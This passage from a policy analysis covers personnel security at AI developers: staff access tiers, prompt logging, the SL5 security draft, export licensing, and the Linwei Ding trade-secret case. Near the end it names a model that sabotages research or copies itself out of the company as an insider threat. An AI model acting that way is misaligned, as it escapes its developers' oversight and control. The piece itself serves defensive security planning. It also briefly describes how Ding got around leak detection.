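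The proposal is sensible, but its middle group is probably too large. If a developer's programmers all use the unreleased model to write code, "those who query unreleased models" includes most of the technical staff. A contacts review of that whole group would flag many people for having parents in China. Dividing the group by whether the model's safeguards are on would be better, since a programmer using a safeguarded model can do much less harm than an evaluator using one without safeguards.

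The status check for most staff also needs care, since a developer has no export reason to ask its accountants about their immigration status.

Employees will also want to know how the company assigned them to a group. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. RUSI was writing about outside researchers and governments, but the questions apply equally to staff. A developer could publish its criteria internally and let someone outside the security team hear appeals.

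### Logging questions and answers

Khawam and Schnabel argue that logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs deters misuse, helps a company find violations, and provides the records it would need for a voluntary disclosure.

The volume of logs is manageable if software screens them first. Suppose 700 employees each ask 60 questions a day, which comes to 882,000 exchanges in a month of 21 working days. If the software flags one in every 1,000 and a person needs five minutes to check each, the checks take about 74 hours a month, or roughly half of one person's job. The estimate depends heavily on the share flagged. If the software flagged one in 100, the company would need about five reviewers.

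Logs also create new risks because they collect the most dangerous answers in one place. The developer has to protect the logs as carefully as the tests that produced those answers, and reviewers need authorization for whatever they might read. A log also records a release only after it has happened, so for the most hazardous subjects, a developer would do better to have the model refuse to answer anyone outside the testing team.

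### The SL5 standard

A stricter set of rules comes from the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes security engineers from AI developers. It takes its name from the highest security level in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which argued that developers need to invest much more in security than they were on track to.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is meant to defend against an attack by a state with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

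The draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The obligations increase with the level:

| Level | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, and restrictions on second jobs |
| 4 | Two-person approval for critical operations, and giving notice of travel |
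| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's form for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. Levels 4 and 5 add interviews with the employee and references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

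The weights sit in isolated enclaves. Staff can't write and run code there interactively, because every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. At least one level 5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights from being sent out even if the other defenses fail.

The draft's escort rule looks impractical for a large research staff. Any computer that can access a protected model must be in a secure "Red Zone", and only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. If a company had 20 custodians and 680 other employees who needed the model, each custodian would have to escort 34 colleagues. The company would have to move most of its researchers to level 5, which the draft reserves for custodians, or deny most of them access to the model.

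### How the proposals differ

Khawam and Schnabel's proposal in Just Security addresses the legal risk that a foreign employee may receive controlled information. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to stop theft and sabotage by anyone, so its levels apply to US citizens too. Khawam and Schnabel want to log a model's answers because some may be controlled technology, while the SL5 draft protects them because a competitor could use them to copy the model.

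A developer can start on the control plan right away with its existing offices and servers. Meeting the full SL5 standard would take years because it requires shielded buildings and new security features in AI chips. But the developer could adopt the SL5 rules on second jobs, travel and two-person approval much sooner, and these would cover a gap in a plan aimed at foreign persons.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and say developers may need government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national program that includes personnel security to reach SL5.

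### What the government offers on vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and running joint security exercises.

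Those four words are the memorandum's only text on vetting. It sets no standard for passing, doesn't name the agency that would do the checks, and gives employees no way to challenge the result. The word "may" also lets the agencies form partnerships without offering any vetting. The 120 days ended in early October 2026.

Commerce is not one of the agencies responsible for the partnerships. A Chinese engineer could therefore pass government vetting and still need a BIS license for the same work. If the government wants vetting to help companies keep foreign staff, BIS could agree to count a favorable result when it reviews a license application.

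### What developers and the White House accord disclose

Developers' security staff have helped shape the stricter proposals. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others. It says these contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it, so their help isn't evidence that either company sorts its staff into five levels.

A better source may come from the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted:

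- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments covers which employees may use unreleased models or copy weights. "Technical safety controls" could include limits on staff access, and companies have good reason to include them, since an employee who can turn off a model's safeguards can defeat most other controls. But a company could meet the January deadline with standards that cover only the model's behavior. The timetables due in December should give the first indication of whether companies will include limits on staff access.

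### How many employees are foreign persons

The effect of any nationality rule depends on how many employees it would cover, a number that developers don't publish. The estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad dates from July 2023. Just Security also cites newer figures from MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent did their undergraduate studies in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

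These figures show how much American AI research depends on people from China, but they don't measure how many employees the deemed export rule covers. They are based on where people studied, and a graduate of a Beijing university may since have become a US citizen. They also include academics, so the share at a company could be different. A developer should use its visa records to count its own foreign persons before another order arrives.

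### A hypothetical developer with 1,000 staff

Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 700 work with unreleased models. In the invented numbers below, 35 percent of the programmers and researchers are foreign persons, and the shares in the other groups are lower.

| Access | Staff | Foreign persons | Checks | Licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unreleased models | 300 | 30 | Search of restricted-party lists | 0 |
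| Unreleased model, safeguards on | 500 | 175 | The same search, with all questions and answers logged | 0 |
| Training code and methods | 140 | 49 | Contacts review and limits on second jobs | 1 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 40 | 10 | Contacts review, and approval of who may read each test's answers | 2 |
| Weights and safeguard settings | 20 | 4 | Questionnaire, interviews, continuous vetting and two-person approval | 0 |
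| Total | 1,000 | 268 | | 3 |

Staff in the lower rows also go through the checks in the first two. The one license in the third row is for a Chinese engineer who designs the company's own chips using 3E001 files covered by an older national security control. Five of the ten foreign evaluators come from countries for which the technology needs no license, and two need licenses. The other three are Chinese. Their tests might produce ITAR technical data, so the company moves these evaluators to tests based on published answers. The four foreign custodians need no license unless BIS sends the company an is-informed letter.

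If a list search takes one hour per person, a contacts review six hours and a full custodian check 40 hours, vetting everyone takes 2,880 hours, or less than a year and a half of one person's work. Reviewing the contacts of the 500 ordinary users would add 3,000 hours. The company can afford the labor for either, but the main drawback of the wider review would be the delay for people whose only "contact" is a relative.

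The company should apply each check to everyone in the group, including citizens. This catches more risks and avoids singling out immigrants. It doesn't fully solve the discrimination problem, because a question about ties to China will affect Chinese-born citizens more than their colleagues even when everyone has to answer it.

A blanket bar on foreign persons would instead remove 238 of the 700 people who work with unreleased models, or 34 percent. It would remove four of the 20 custodians and add no checks on the other 16. If the government let the company apply for individual licenses, it would need 238, more than a quarter of the roughly 900 deemed export applications that all American employers once filed in a year.

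The 34 percent comes from the assumed shares of foreign staff. If half of the 700 were foreign persons, the bar would remove 350. The tiered plan is less sensitive to that share, because the number of licenses depends mainly on who designs chips and who runs the hazardous tests.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google software engineer, shows what these rules might have caught. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarizes the 2024 indictment, which says Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centers that train its AI models. Ding had access to confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software and the models they ran.

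| Date | What prosecutors alleged |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding began uploading Google files to a personal cloud account |
| June 13, 2022 | A Chinese startup's emails indicated that it had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer |
| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | Ding was in China, where he helped the startup raise money |
| May 2, 2023 | The uploads ended, after more than 500 files |
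| By May 30, 2023 | Ding had founded his own AI company |
| December 2023 | A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China |

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling as finding no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

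On September 1, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

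A deemed export license probably wouldn't have prevented the thefts. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give Ding's immigration status. If he had a green card, Google didn't need a license to share technology with him. Otherwise, it needed one only if some of the technology was on the control list and no exclusion applied. BIS would then have reviewed his history around 2019, three years before the first upload, and probably found nothing. The license would have let him do his job.

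If Ding was a foreign person, a nationality bar would have kept him from the files, but it would also have kept out every other foreign engineer on the project. If he had a green card, a bar that used the export definition would not have covered him, because that definition does not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

Vetting Ding at hiring would have had the same weakness as a license review, because he took the outside jobs later. Repeated screening would have had a better chance, but the uploads lasted only 346 days. A check every 18 months would have had about a 63 percent chance of falling in that period, and a check every 13 months about 87 percent. The check would still have had to uncover a job that Ding was hiding. A government check for links to Chinese intelligence might have found nothing, given what the judge wrote about Ding's colleagues.

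Travel notices would have been more useful. An engineer who spends five months in China must either report the trip or hide it, and the company can check the notice against login locations and badge records. The SL5 draft also calls for entrances that check more than a badge, which would have made it harder for a colleague to scan in for Ding. But the colleague did so seven months after the last upload, so stricter entrance checks would not have prevented the uploads.

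File logs would have shown Ding opening documents he was allowed to open. Five hundred files in 346 days is about ten a week, far below the etcher firm's alarm threshold of 100 a day. According to the indictment, Ding got around Google's system for detecting data leaks by pasting text into a notes application and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. A log of questions to a model would not have recorded his file access, copying or uploads.

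A limit on outgoing data designed for model weights might not have stopped him either, because 500 documents contain far less data than the weights do. The SL5 draft's air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, would have blocked the uploads, but it wouldn't stop someone from photographing a screen. A cheaper measure is to block uploads to personal accounts from any computer that can open the most sensitive files.

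### What carries over from export control

The most useful feature of a deemed export license is that it limits employees to the minimum access they need for a described job. Prosecutors said the material stolen from Google included chip blueprints. If Google had first had to explain in writing why Ding, a data center programmer, needed each type of file, it might have decided that he didn't need the blueprints. The same limit works equally well for American engineers, so a company can apply it without asking about nationality.

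Named custodians and access records also carry over easily to AI models. The etcher firm has to protect a recipe before it sells the first machine. Similarly, an AI developer should set access rules before training ends, because its own staff may be the first people to use a model without safeguards.

The deemed export rule is a poor guide to which employees pose a risk, because it ignores citizens and permanent residents. An American custodian who sells the weights to a foreign government breaks other laws, but a company that checks only foreign persons has little chance of noticing beforehand.

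Control plans also depend on management wanting to protect the technology. A chief executive could order a custodian to copy the weights for an unauthorized project or remove safeguards from a model for private use. Two-person approval helps only if the second person can refuse without losing their job. Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the secure facilities, and that person may report to the same chief executive. The board committees and outside auditors in the White House accord could provide a better check if the companies gave them access logs and let custodians contact them directly.

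AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for employees, pose another problem. An agent isn't a foreign person, so showing it a controlled file is not in itself a deemed export, but the agent may then summarize the contents for a foreign user. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, nobody can tell from the access records whether the agent or the employee opened a file.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many of their defenses against spies would help, but their draft includes no measures specific to such models. A developer can start by giving each agent its own account and a named human owner, and by letting it open only files that both it and its user may see. The developer should also require both approvals for moving weights to come from people, because otherwise an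 engineer could make the request and have an agent approve it.
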